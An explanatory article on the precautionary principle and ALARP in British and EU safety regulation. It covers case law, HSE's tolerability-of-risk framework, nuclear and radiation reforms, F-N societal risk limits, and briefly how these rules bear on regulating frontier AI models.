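# The precautionary principle and ALARP in technology regulation, and their application to AI risk

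## What the two rules ask, and the terms they use

Regulators of dangerous technology use the precautionary principle and ALARP to decide how much risk to allow. ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British industrial safety law, where it covers ordinary workplaces as well as railways, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, and the European Union also applies it to food and to human, animal and plant health. Both rules are now also part of the debate over how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI).

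Under ALARP, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. British statutes mostly use a different phrase, "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, treats the two as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its staff, a firm should adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test goes back to the English case of Edwards v National Coal Board (1949).

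ALARP leaves some risk in place. HSE tells its staff to expect that harm will sometimes occur even where a firm has met the standard, since only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for the nuclear industry and its regulators, also distinguishes the legal duty from eliminating risk at any cost.

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty about a serious threat is no reason to put off measures against it. Governments agreed to this in 1992 in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Stronger versions require authorities to act, or require whoever creates the threat to prove that their activity or product is safe. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, took a moderate position in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000).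 It distinguished precaution from the pursuit of zero risk and allowed responses ranging from a binding law to a research project or a recommendation. It added that in some cases the right response may be not to act.

A firm or an inspector therefore uses ALARP to decide how far a risk they accept as real must be reduced, while an authority uses the precautionary principle to decide whether to act at all on a risk that science has not yet established. ALARP is a duty on the business that creates the risk, and the UK government advises that only the risks and costs of that business count when a regulator judges whether it has complied. The precautionary principle is mainly a tool for public decision-makers, and the European Commission expects them to compare the costs of acting and of not acting for the EU as a whole.

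### Hazard, risk and responsibility

Safety regulators distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase or asbestos dust. The risk is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A drum of solvent is the same hazard in a locked store as beside a welding bench, but the risk is much higher beside the bench.

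HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator reaches its decisions, uses the distinction throughout. (HSE said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of the document's framework.) HSE draws the distinction for a practical reason. For example, it prefers to treat the storage of a flammable liquid as the hazard, although the "true" hazard is arguably the liquid's chemistry, because that points towards things a firm can do, such as keeping less of the liquid on site or switching to a safer one. HSE expects firms to deal with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, not to list every conceivable danger. Whether an unlikely event such as an earthquake counts depends on how bad its consequences would be.

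A statement of risk needs both a likelihood and the outcome it refers to. "One in a thousand" means nothing without the outcome and the period it covers. HSE accepts likelihoods given as probabilities, as frequencies such as cases per year, or in plain words such as "negligible" or "significant".

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures are in place. The duty holder is the person or firm legally responsible for controlling a risk. In Britain this is usually whoever creates the risk. According to HSE, those with duties include employers, the self-employed, designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers. They are responsible for protecting both their own workers and members of the public whom the work may harm.

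Regulators also distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that one exposed person dies, from societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many. Suppose that 1,000 people work at a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying there in any year. On average, one worker will die there every ten years. That average could come from single deaths about a decade apart, or from one explosion every thousand years that kills a hundred people. The individual risk is the same in both cases, but only the explosion is a societal risk.

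HSE gives such events separate attention because a disaster can provoke a political response and destroy public trust in the institutions meant to prevent it. People also tend to tolerate risks they choose far more readily than risks others impose on them.

Assessors usually calculate individual risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest a nuclear site. This stops a firm from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing its staff every few months so that no real person is exposed for long.

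### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Risk" also has a narrower meaning, and the choice between the two rules often depends on it. In this sense, people face a risk when they know what could go wrong and have probabilities good enough to calculate with. They face uncertainty when they know which factors matter but cannot say with any precision how likely the harm is or what form it would take. They face ignorance when they are unaware of the factors.

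Uncertainty has several sources, and HSE handles them differently. When data are sparse, statisticians can put confidence limits around an estimate and test how much it changes when they vary an input. The model behind the estimate may also be wrong. For example, engineers who predict how fast a crack will grow in the wall of a pressure vessel must make assumptions about the material and the stresses it has already borne, and other engineers may dispute all of them. Where nobody can test the rival models, the decision rests on expert judgement, and much depends on who picked the experts. Some systems are also so sensitive to their starting conditions that two that seem identical at the start end up in different states.

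These techniques do not work against ignorance, since nobody can put confidence limits on a hazard they have not identified. HSE's remedies for ignorance are less exact: consulting many disciplines and interested groups, and exposing the reasoning to outside criticism early.

As uncertainty grows, HSE's assessors rely less on measurement and more on assumption. If they can say very little about how likely an event is, they assume it will happen and consider only its consequences. If the consequences are unclear, they assume some and work from those. They choose cautious assumptions because they cannot test them.

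Learning more about a risk does not by itself reduce it. Engineers learn more about when a critical component may fail by inspecting it frequently, but it remains just as likely to fail until someone repairs or replaces it.

### A factory with records and a chemical without them

An imaginary factory that stamps metal parts has recorded twelve serious hand injuries at its presses in thirty years, or 0.4 a year. The owners could fit guards that stop a press when a hand crosses a beam of light. Experience at similar plants suggests that the guards would prevent three in four of these injuries. Over a working life of ten years, they would prevent three of an expected four injuries. If the guards cost £90,000, that is £30,000 for each injury prevented.

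ALARP is easy to apply here. The owners must fit the guards unless they can show that £30,000 is grossly more than it is worth to save someone from a serious hand injury, which would be hard. With the guards fitted, the remaining risk is one injury a decade. If an engineer then proposed removing that risk by having robots load the presses, at a cost of £5 million over the same ten years, the owners would have a strong argument for refusing, and the risk would be ALARP with the guards alone.

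In practice, decisions are often simpler. HSE inspectors mostly compare a firm's precautions with recognised good practice, and if comparable plants routinely fit such guards, nobody needs to do the calculation.

HSE warns that accident records can mislead when the sample is small, that a short period may miss representative accidents, and that a long one may include accidents that developed differently from the one in question. If the factory replaced its presses ten years ago, the first twenty years of its records cover machines it no longer has. The owners can still make an estimate, though these problems change it, sometimes by a lot.

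Suppose the same factory wants to clean its parts with a new solvent. No worker has used it yet, so none has fallen ill from it. But its molecule resembles that of a substance known to cause cancer, and any cancers might take twenty years to appear. Sealed cleaning equipment would again cost £90,000. It might prevent no cancers or dozens, and there is no record to show which. The owners could even try to argue under ALARP that, because nobody has shown that the solvent harms anyone, the equipment has no benefit and its cost is grossly disproportionate.

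The precautionary principle blocks this argument. HSE invokes the principle where there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote, and where the evidence is too uncertain for an ordinary assessment. The good reason can be a close resemblance to something already known to be dangerous, or a sound theory of how the harm would come about. The solvent qualifies because of its resemblance. HSE also does not treat an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it concedes that a long and thorough search that finds nothing may be a sign of safety. In practice, it assumes that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and imposes very strict controls on that basis.

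An authority that has decided to act must still choose between a ban, sealed equipment and some lesser measure. The European Commission wants the authority to examine the costs and benefits of these options and to keep its choice open to review as the science develops. If later studies find the solvent safe, the authority can relax the controls. If they show how many cancers a given exposure causes, the solvent becomes the same sort of problem as the presses.

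ALARP still applies when a technology is new. HSE expects firms to follow any existing good practice that fits, and then to work out from first principles how the remaining risk compares with the cost of reducing it. That comparison needs at least a rough estimate of the risk, and for the solvent the only estimate available comes from a precautionary assumption. HSE uses both rules for this reason, and describes its approach to assessing and managing risk as "inherently precautionary".

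Neither rule covers a danger that nobody suspects. Suppose the solvent damages workers' hearing, but nobody thought to test for this. The owners have no reason to include deafness in their calculation. The authority has no ground for precaution against it either, because the European Commission requires someone to have identified a potentially dangerous effect before the principle is invoked. Equipment sealed for other reasons would happen to protect the workers' hearing too.

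### Why both rules came to AI

Much of the argument about regulating AI concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software, and which other firms can build into their own products. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers release new ones. The older terms apply fairly well to AI. For example, a model's ability to find security holes in software is a hazard. The risk also depends on who can use the model and for what, and the residual risk is what remains once the developer's safeguards are in place.

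AI regulators took up both rules because the technology has features that call for each of them. The worst harms they fear include an attack or accident that kills a very large number of people, and there is almost no accident record from which to estimate how likely such harms are. The precautionary principle gives regulators a reason to act before the evidence is complete. AI is also useful, and a government that banned it would give up a great deal, so regulators need a way to decide how much safety to demand and at what cost, which is the question ALARP was designed to address. British employers already have duties of this kind. HSE (2026) noted in its January board minutes that the law requires duty holders to identify and manage workplace risks, including those from the use of AI. Applying ALARP to a catastrophe caused by a frontier model is much harder, because an inspector usually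 starts from past accidents and recognised good practice, and here both are thin or missing.

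## The legal test of "reasonably practicable"

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a case about a death in a Welsh coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from its side and killed him. The side was hard fireclay, and the National Coal Board, which ran the mine, had not propped or lined it. A fossilised tree had left a slippery surface in the clay, and the rock did not bind to it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do this was liable unless it proved that securing them had not been reasonably practicable.

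The Board argued that the side of the roadway had looked strong and that nothing had pointed to the defect. It also argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board in 1949 because the Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, and had never weighed the risk in this one against the cost of supporting it.

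HSE built its guidance for inspectors on two passages from the judgments. In the first, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and must do so before the accident. To escape liability, the owner must show a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". In the second, Lord Justice Tucker said that with a greater risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost". An expense that excuses a firm from dealing with a slight risk may therefore not excuse it from dealing with a serious one.

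### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety law. The committee reported in 1972 that there was too much of it, with nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations, many of them detailed rules for particular trades or machines. It thought that so many rules encouraged managers and workers to see safety as the inspectors' job. It recommended a single Act with general duties, backed by codes of practice that officials could update more easily than a statute.

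Parliament adopted this approach in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Every employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work, and must protect other people from the risks of its work to the same standard. These duties are not limited to particular machines or substances, so they also cover technology invented since 1974.

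The Act also puts part of the burden of proof on the accused. In a prosecution for breach of these duties, the prosecutor must first show that the firm exposed people to a risk, but not that anyone was harmed. In a 1993 case about legionella bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough. Under section 40, the accused must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

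The prosecution normally has to prove every element of a criminal offence, but section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In Davies v Health and Safety Executive (2002), the Court of Appeal found section 40 compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the accused is well placed to know what else it could have done. The accused has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, but a firm with no record of why it rejected a precaution would find that harder.

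### How HSE applies the test

HSE published its guidelines on the test in 2001. It accepts that the courts make the final decision on whether a firm has complied, and that they have said little about what "reasonably practicable" means.

Inspectors usually start from good practice. There are often only a few ways to control a common hazard, and HSE has usually accepted one of them as meeting the legal standard. It publishes many of these accepted methods in approved codes of practice and in its guidance. Whoever established the practice has already considered the risks and costs. But a firm that relies on it still has the legal duty, and must check that the practice fits its work and covers all its risks.

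A precaution does not count as good practice just because the whole industry uses it. An industry may have settled on too low a standard, and new technology may make a higher one reasonably practicable. HSE therefore keeps its list under review and expects firms to do the same.

HSE wrote its ALARP guidance for work that has no settled good practice or could end in disaster, according to its *Expert guidance on risk management*. In these situations the firm has to assess the risk and the sacrifice itself. HSE wants it to look at the whole system first and then at each location, because a measure that costs too much to apply everywhere may still be reasonably practicable where the danger is greatest or the work is cheapest. The Coal Board lost its case because it had not made this kind of assessment.

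The sacrifice includes the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and any production the firm loses because of it. It also includes the cost of a temporary shutdown, though HSE expects firms to keep this down, for example by doing the work during planned maintenance. The firm must subtract any savings the measure brings. HSE ignores both the firm's finances and the viability of the project, so a struggling company must meet the same standard as a rich competitor.

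HSE calls the requirement of gross disproportion a bias on the side of safety and has never set a formula for how large that bias should be. It believes the bias should grow with the risk, partly because estimates of risk are imprecise and mistakes lead to more deaths when the risk is high. It concedes that no authoritative case settles the point. It also wants firms to give extra weight to societal risk, though the courts have given no guidance on that either.

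Often several measures pass the test, and the firm must then choose the one that leaves the least risk. Suppose a firm can buy either of two machine guards. The first costs £20,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £50,000. The second costs £60,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £80,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the first guard, which yields a net gain of £30,000 against £20,000 for the second. Under HSE's rule the firm must buy the second, because it prevents more harm and its cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

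If a business cannot achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE will not reject that design and will ask only how far the firm can reduce the design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare. The owner of an old plant may have to do less than the builder of a new one, because adding a safety measure later can cost more, can endanger the people who install it, and brings benefits for fewer years.

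A measure can also move a risk from one group of people to another. If a factory installs fans that blow workshop fumes into the street, the employer must subtract the harm to passers-by from the benefit to workers. If a measure instead creates a different hazard, HSE expects the employer to make both risks ALARP separately. For example, screens on scaffolding can protect people below from falling objects, but the scaffolders who put them up could fall. If the scaffolders' risk, once reduced, would still be greater than the one the screens prevent, the employer should not use the screens.

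HSE is reviewing these guidelines, according to a page on its website that was last updated on 30 June 2025 and was still in place in December 2025. HSE refers readers to the National Archives for the old text, which it calls "historical".

### Two challenges in court

The European Commission took the United Kingdom to the EU's Court of Justice over the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to their work. It lets governments limit an employer's responsibility for exceptional or unforeseeable events, but does not mention cost. The Commission argued that employers were therefore responsible for any other harm to their workers, and that Britain had added its own exception. The British government replied that its law already made employers criminally liable unless they could prove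 a narrow defence.

In June 2007, the court dismissed Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05). It held that the directive did not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had failed to show that the British wording broke EU law. The phrase "reasonably practicable" therefore stayed in the law, but the court did not rule on how large a disproportion should excuse an employer.

The second challenge concerned the word "gross". In Baker v Quantum Clothing Group (2011), a woman who had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from 1971 to 1989 claimed the noise had damaged her hearing. The noise was between 85 and 90 decibels, and a 1972 government code of practice had recommended a limit of 90. The Supreme Court rejected her claim by three votes to two. The majority judged the employer by the knowledge and standards of the time, while the dissenting judges thought employers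 should have known by 1976 that lower levels could cause harm.

Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In his view, an employer had only to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his view binds other courts. The case was brought under the Factories Act 1961, which used the phrase "reasonably practicable" as the 1974 Act does, and it mainly concerned what employers should have known. HSE's guidelines on gross disproportion were ten years old at the time of the judgment.

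### The proposal to drop "gross"

The dispute over "gross" reached the government in 2025, when the Prime Minister asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to review nuclear regulation. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), published that November, made 47 recommendations and argued that firms and regulators had come to concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

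One of the Taskforce's examples was the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design with its spent fuel pool high in the building. Some inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, objected. They cited as good practice a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a British reactor of a fundamentally different type. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but the dispute had added significant time and cost. According to the Taskforce, firms often add precautions they consider unnecessary because they expect this to take less effort than arguing with the regulator. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued over earthquake protection for a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

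These examples are better evidence of poor practice than of a bad legal test. The Taskforce itself called the alternatives for the fuel pool grossly disproportionate, so the existing test allowed the firm to refuse them. It also found that most ALARP assessments in the industry rest on qualitative argument, with little calculation of costs. Changing one word of the test would not remove people's fear of the severe consequences of a nuclear failure, to which the British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* attributes the pressure on ALARP.

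The Taskforce nevertheless wanted the law changed as well, partly because it wanted firms to use more cost-benefit analysis and found the case law inconsistent. One early judgment had asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, later ones had required gross disproportion, and Lord Mance had then rejected the word. The Taskforce also said that no other country used it. It recommended new regulations under the 1974 Act that would ask simply what is proportionate, taking account of:

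- the nature of the hazard and how likely it is;
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people;
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
- any relevant government or regulatory policy;
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The law firm Burges Salmon, which advises nuclear clients, reports in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* that it had proposed almost the same test to the Taskforce.

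The change would matter most for measures that cost somewhat more than they are worth. Suppose a precaution costs £90,000 and prevents harm valued at £60,000. A firm would probably have to adopt it under the gross disproportion test, but could probably refuse it if costs and benefits counted equally. The last item on the list could matter even more. At present a firm cannot refuse a precaution on the grounds that it would make a project unprofitable. Under the proposed test, the firm could argue that the precaution would stop a power station from being built, and that the country needs the power.

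HSE's reason for the bias remains a valid objection to the proposal. Estimates of rare accidents are uncertain, and an even balance gives no protection when the risk is underestimated. The Taskforce only partly answered this objection by asking for a clear acknowledgement of the nature and level of the risks.

The government accepted all the recommendations in principle within days and issued guidance on ALARP. Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the Future* lists the guidance's nine principles, which mostly concern how firms and regulators should work together, for example through early engagement and ways to obtain a second opinion. The principles do not change the legal test.

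In March 2026, the UK government published its full response, *Building our nuclear nation*. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas the Taskforce had wanted to replace it. They said the definition would help employers in the nuclear industry. They also said it must maintain the protection of workers and the public, and gave Parliament the same assurance. If they keep to it, the definition could reduce arguments about what the law means, but it could not excuse firms from much of what they must do now.

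The UK government planned to consult on the definition by summer 2026 and finish any changes by the end of the year. In May, it also announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), published in July by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, noted that the government had said very little about the bill's contents and warned that the Taskforce's version of the test could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act.

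Other critics complain that reform is too slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still aimed to finish the overhaul by the end of 2027.

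ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. Wangmo reported that it has published a policy clarifying that good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it. ONR also consulted until 18 September on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, the structured arguments nuclear firms make to show that their risks are ALARP. It expects to publish the final principles in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

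### ALARA, the version for radiation

Radiation protection has its own form of the test, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose advice underlies the rules in many countries, sets three requirements. Any use of radiation must do more good than harm, nobody's dose may exceed a fixed limit, and doses must be as low as reasonably achievable given economic and social factors. ONR considers ALARA broadly equivalent to ALARP, according to the Taskforce.

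ALARA applies even where doses are within the legal limit. It rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If that is right, a worker at half the limit still faces some risk that may be worth reducing. Critics of the model believe there is a dose below which radiation does no harm.

The United States has begun to abandon ALARA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, to reconsider both the principle and the model behind it. The Energy Department announced on 12 January 2026 that it had stopped using ALARA. Flanakin welcomed the decision in *"As Low as Reasonably Achievable" (ALARA) Ignored Reality*. On 15 July the NRC proposed to drop ALARA from its own rules. It took comments until 31 August and, as of July,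 expected to finish the rule within months.

The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which the required precautions become stricter as workers' expected doses approach the legal limit. But it decided to keep the linear model. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the agency found that the evidence did not support naming a dose below which radiation is safe. On that reasoning, doses below the limit still carry some risk, but operators would no longer have a general duty to reduce them wherever they reasonably could.

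The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without changing the dose limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation* (2026). Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told the newspaper that ALARA had made regulation a "moving target". The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits because of its remaining rules and industry practice, and because work in higher-radiation areas is slower and more expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, though still below the cap. The UK government has also decided to keep the linear model and its legal dose limits, but British operators must still reduce doses below those limits where reasonably practicable.

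## How limits of tolerable risk are set

A firm could pass the ALARP test and still run a very dangerous plant if every further precaution cost grossly more than it was worth. HSE therefore combines the test with two levels of risk in its tolerability of risk framework. It treats risks above the upper level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and rarely asks for more precautions against risks below the lower level.

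### From Sizewell B to a general framework

The framework began with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. In his 1986 report, the inquiry's inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of nuclear risk that workers and the public could tolerate. He wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, but thought people had too little information to form one. Many experts disagreed, some because they thought the figures were too uncertain and difficult for the public, and others because they thought most people only wanted to believe there was no risk.

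The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which compared nuclear risks with more familiar ones and set out the standards HSE applied. William Holmes, an HSE official, described it in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* as a move away from the premise that things were either safe or not. HSE revised the document in 1992, after public comments and a second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes QC, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. By then HSE was using the approach for other major industrial hazards. In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended it to all risks under the 1974 Act.

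HSE distinguishes "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to secure some benefit, trust that it is under proper control, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". HSE is referring to the willingness of society as a whole, so a risk can be tolerable even if some of the people exposed to it are unwilling to live with it.

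### The three regions

HSE divides the framework into three regions and draws it as a triangle that widens towards the top as risk increases. A risk's position in the triangle depends on the danger to individuals and on what HSE calls societal concerns, which include public reaction to a disaster and unfairness to vulnerable groups.

Risks in the top region are unacceptable. A firm whose activity falls there must reduce the risk or stop the activity, regardless of cost. In 1992 HSE said that employers had to meet these basic standards even if doing so put them out of business. The 2001 version allows an activity to continue for "exceptional reasons", and HSE notes that a society may tolerate more risk in war than in peace.

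A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the firm properly assesses it using the best available scientific evidence or advice, ensures that the remaining risk is ALARP, and reviews the risk periodically.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, explained how inspectors applied ALARP to chemical plants and other major-hazard sites. The operator had to list every further measure it could take to reduce the risk and explain why it had not taken each one. This analysis had to be more thorough the closer the risk was to the upper limit of the tolerable region. A written argument could be enough near the bottom of the region, but a site near the top needed a full numerical assessment.

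Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. For these risks, a firm can usually rely on current codes, standards and good practice, but it must keep checking that the risks stay low. It is still legally required to take any further measure that is reasonably practicable. HSE was less strict in 1992, when it said that regulators need not ask for improvements to risks this small.

HSE expects firms that apply ALARP to reduce most risks to the bottom region or close to it, so a firm that has only just got below the upper limit has not finished reducing its risks.

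### Why HSE combined three criteria

HSE cited research that found three "pure" criteria behind the decisions of safety and environmental regulators. HSE uses all three because it objects to relying on any one alone.

Under the equity criterion, everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which in practice means setting a maximum risk to which anyone may be exposed. HSE objects that regulators who rely on such limits often have to assume unrealistic worst cases, and so overestimate the risk, alarm the public and demand precautions at disproportionate cost.

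The utility criterion compares the cost of a precaution with the money value of the harm it prevents. A regulator can weight the comparison towards safety, as British law does with its test of gross disproportion, but the criterion sets no upper limit on risk. It would allow work to continue even if ten workers faced a very high chance of death, provided that protecting them cost enough. It also takes no account of the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable however much they cost to prevent.

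Under the technology criterion, a firm must use state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE objects that this ignores cost. For example, the criterion would require a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

HSE's framework applies an equity criterion in the top region, where the limit protects each person regardless of cost. It relies mainly on a utility criterion in the middle and bottom regions. A technology criterion supplements the other two in every region. HSE also requires good practice as a minimum, whatever the estimated risk, which has much the same effect as the technology criterion.

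The combination removes the main defect of the utility criterion by adding an upper limit. It does less to fix the defect of the equity criterion, because someone must still estimate a risk before comparing it with the limit, and a cautious estimate can put an activity in the top region when its true risk belongs in the middle.

### The limits for one person

HSE applies the framework to every kind of hazard, but it has published general numerical limits only for risks of death. It describes these limits as guidelines to be applied with common sense.

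For workers, the upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. Someone who worked at that level for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE chose the figure in its nuclear document because it judged that this was about the highest risk ordinarily accepted by any substantial group of British workers, such as miners at the coalface, roofers or offshore oil workers in the riskier jobs. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more.

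For members of the public, the upper limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE reasoned that people who have a risk imposed on them should face at most a tenth of the risk a worker may face. It noted that this limit happened to equal the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. HSE chose the factor of ten by judgement and did not derive it from data.

The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million a year for both groups. In 1992 HSE compared this with the chance of a fatal electric shock at home, which does not worry people enough to change how they live. In 2001 HSE added a comparison with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. It also pointed out that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, through heating, lighting and medical equipment.

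Barnes had proposed stricter figures after the Hinkley Point inquiry, including an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year for workers at the plant. HSE rejected this as a standard because an operator could halve its average by counting office staff who never go near the radiation. Barnes also wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE thought new nuclear power stations could achieve this and adopted it as a benchmark for them, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general.

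HSE admitted in 2001 that these upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction. These averages hide the higher risks of the most exposed workers, but they are far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE explained that it had derived the limits from the activities that are hardest to control, and that a hazard dangerous enough to reach them usually causes public concern, which decides whether the risk is acceptable before the limit is applied.

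Public concern can also lead to action on a risk far below the limits. Between 1994 and 1999 the average chance of death from a gas incident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE enforced the law firmly anyway, because some landlords were endangering their tenants, many of them young, to save the cost of a simple safety check.

HSE is stricter about proposed homes than existing ones. It advises planning authorities against most significant housing developments near a chemical plant if the risk to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million a year, and looks more closely at proposals where the risk is between 1 and 10 in a million. The upper figure is a tenth of the general limit for the public. The difference is larger than these figures suggest, because HSE's planning assessments count the chance of a dangerous dose, which would kill only some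 of the people who received it. HSE's reason for being stricter is that refusing permission costs little, whereas making an existing plant safer for its neighbours can cost a great deal. The protection a person gets near a chemical plant therefore depends partly on whether their house was built before the rule, which fits poorly with the idea of an unconditional right.

### The limit for accidents that kill many

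Limits on individual risk do not control societal risk, which regulators assess with an F-N curve. This graph shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes.

The words "or more" matter. Suppose a plant could have three accidents:

- a fire that kills 2 people, once in 500 years;
- an explosion that kills 60, once in 8,000 years;
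- a toxic release that kills 80, once in 10,000 years.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a risk as intolerable if an accident at a single major industrial site could kill 50 or more people and has an estimated frequency of more than 1 in 5,000 a year. A plant would exceed this limit if explosions and toxic releases that kill 50 or more people had a combined frequency of about 1 in 4,400 a year, even if neither type of accident would exceed it alone.

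HSE based this limit on a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After safety improvements, assessors put the chance of an accident there killing or seriously injuring more than 1,500 people at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable. According to HSE's 1992 document, a government advisory committee on the transport of dangerous substances then used Canvey to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident causing 500 deaths.

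The 2001 limit keeps the same frequency but applies it to accidents with a tenth as many deaths. HSE again cited Canvey, but gave no reason for the change when it set out the new figure. It has thus used one political decision about Canvey to support two limits that differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that the decision is only a rough guide to what society will tolerate.

HSE also warns that the figure, a limit from industrial sites, may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The same doubt applies to extending it to AI.

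### What the slope of the line means

HSE's guidance for chemical sites set limits for larger accidents by assuming that the 50-death point lay on a straight line with a slope of −1, so the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold. The formula is F = 0.01/N, because 50 deaths multiplied by a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year is 0.01. The limit is therefore 1 in 50,000 a year for 500 or more deaths and 1 in 500,000 for 5,000 or more.

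The Netherlands adopted a line with a slope of −2 for hazardous plants, so that a tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold. It starts at 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, which gives the formula F = 0.001/N². Dutch authorities treated the line as a guide value and could depart from it if they gave reasons.

The Dutch line is stricter because it is steeper and starts lower. To separate these two effects, the middle column below shows a line with the Dutch slope that passes through the British point.

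| Deaths (N or more) | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 25 billion |

The Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British one at 50 deaths and 50,000 times stricter at 5,000. The Dutch limit on individual risk is also lower, at 1 in a million a year for homes near a hazardous plant. But British firms must keep reducing risks well below the upper limit wherever that is reasonably practicable, so the risks from the two countries' plants may differ much less than the limits do.

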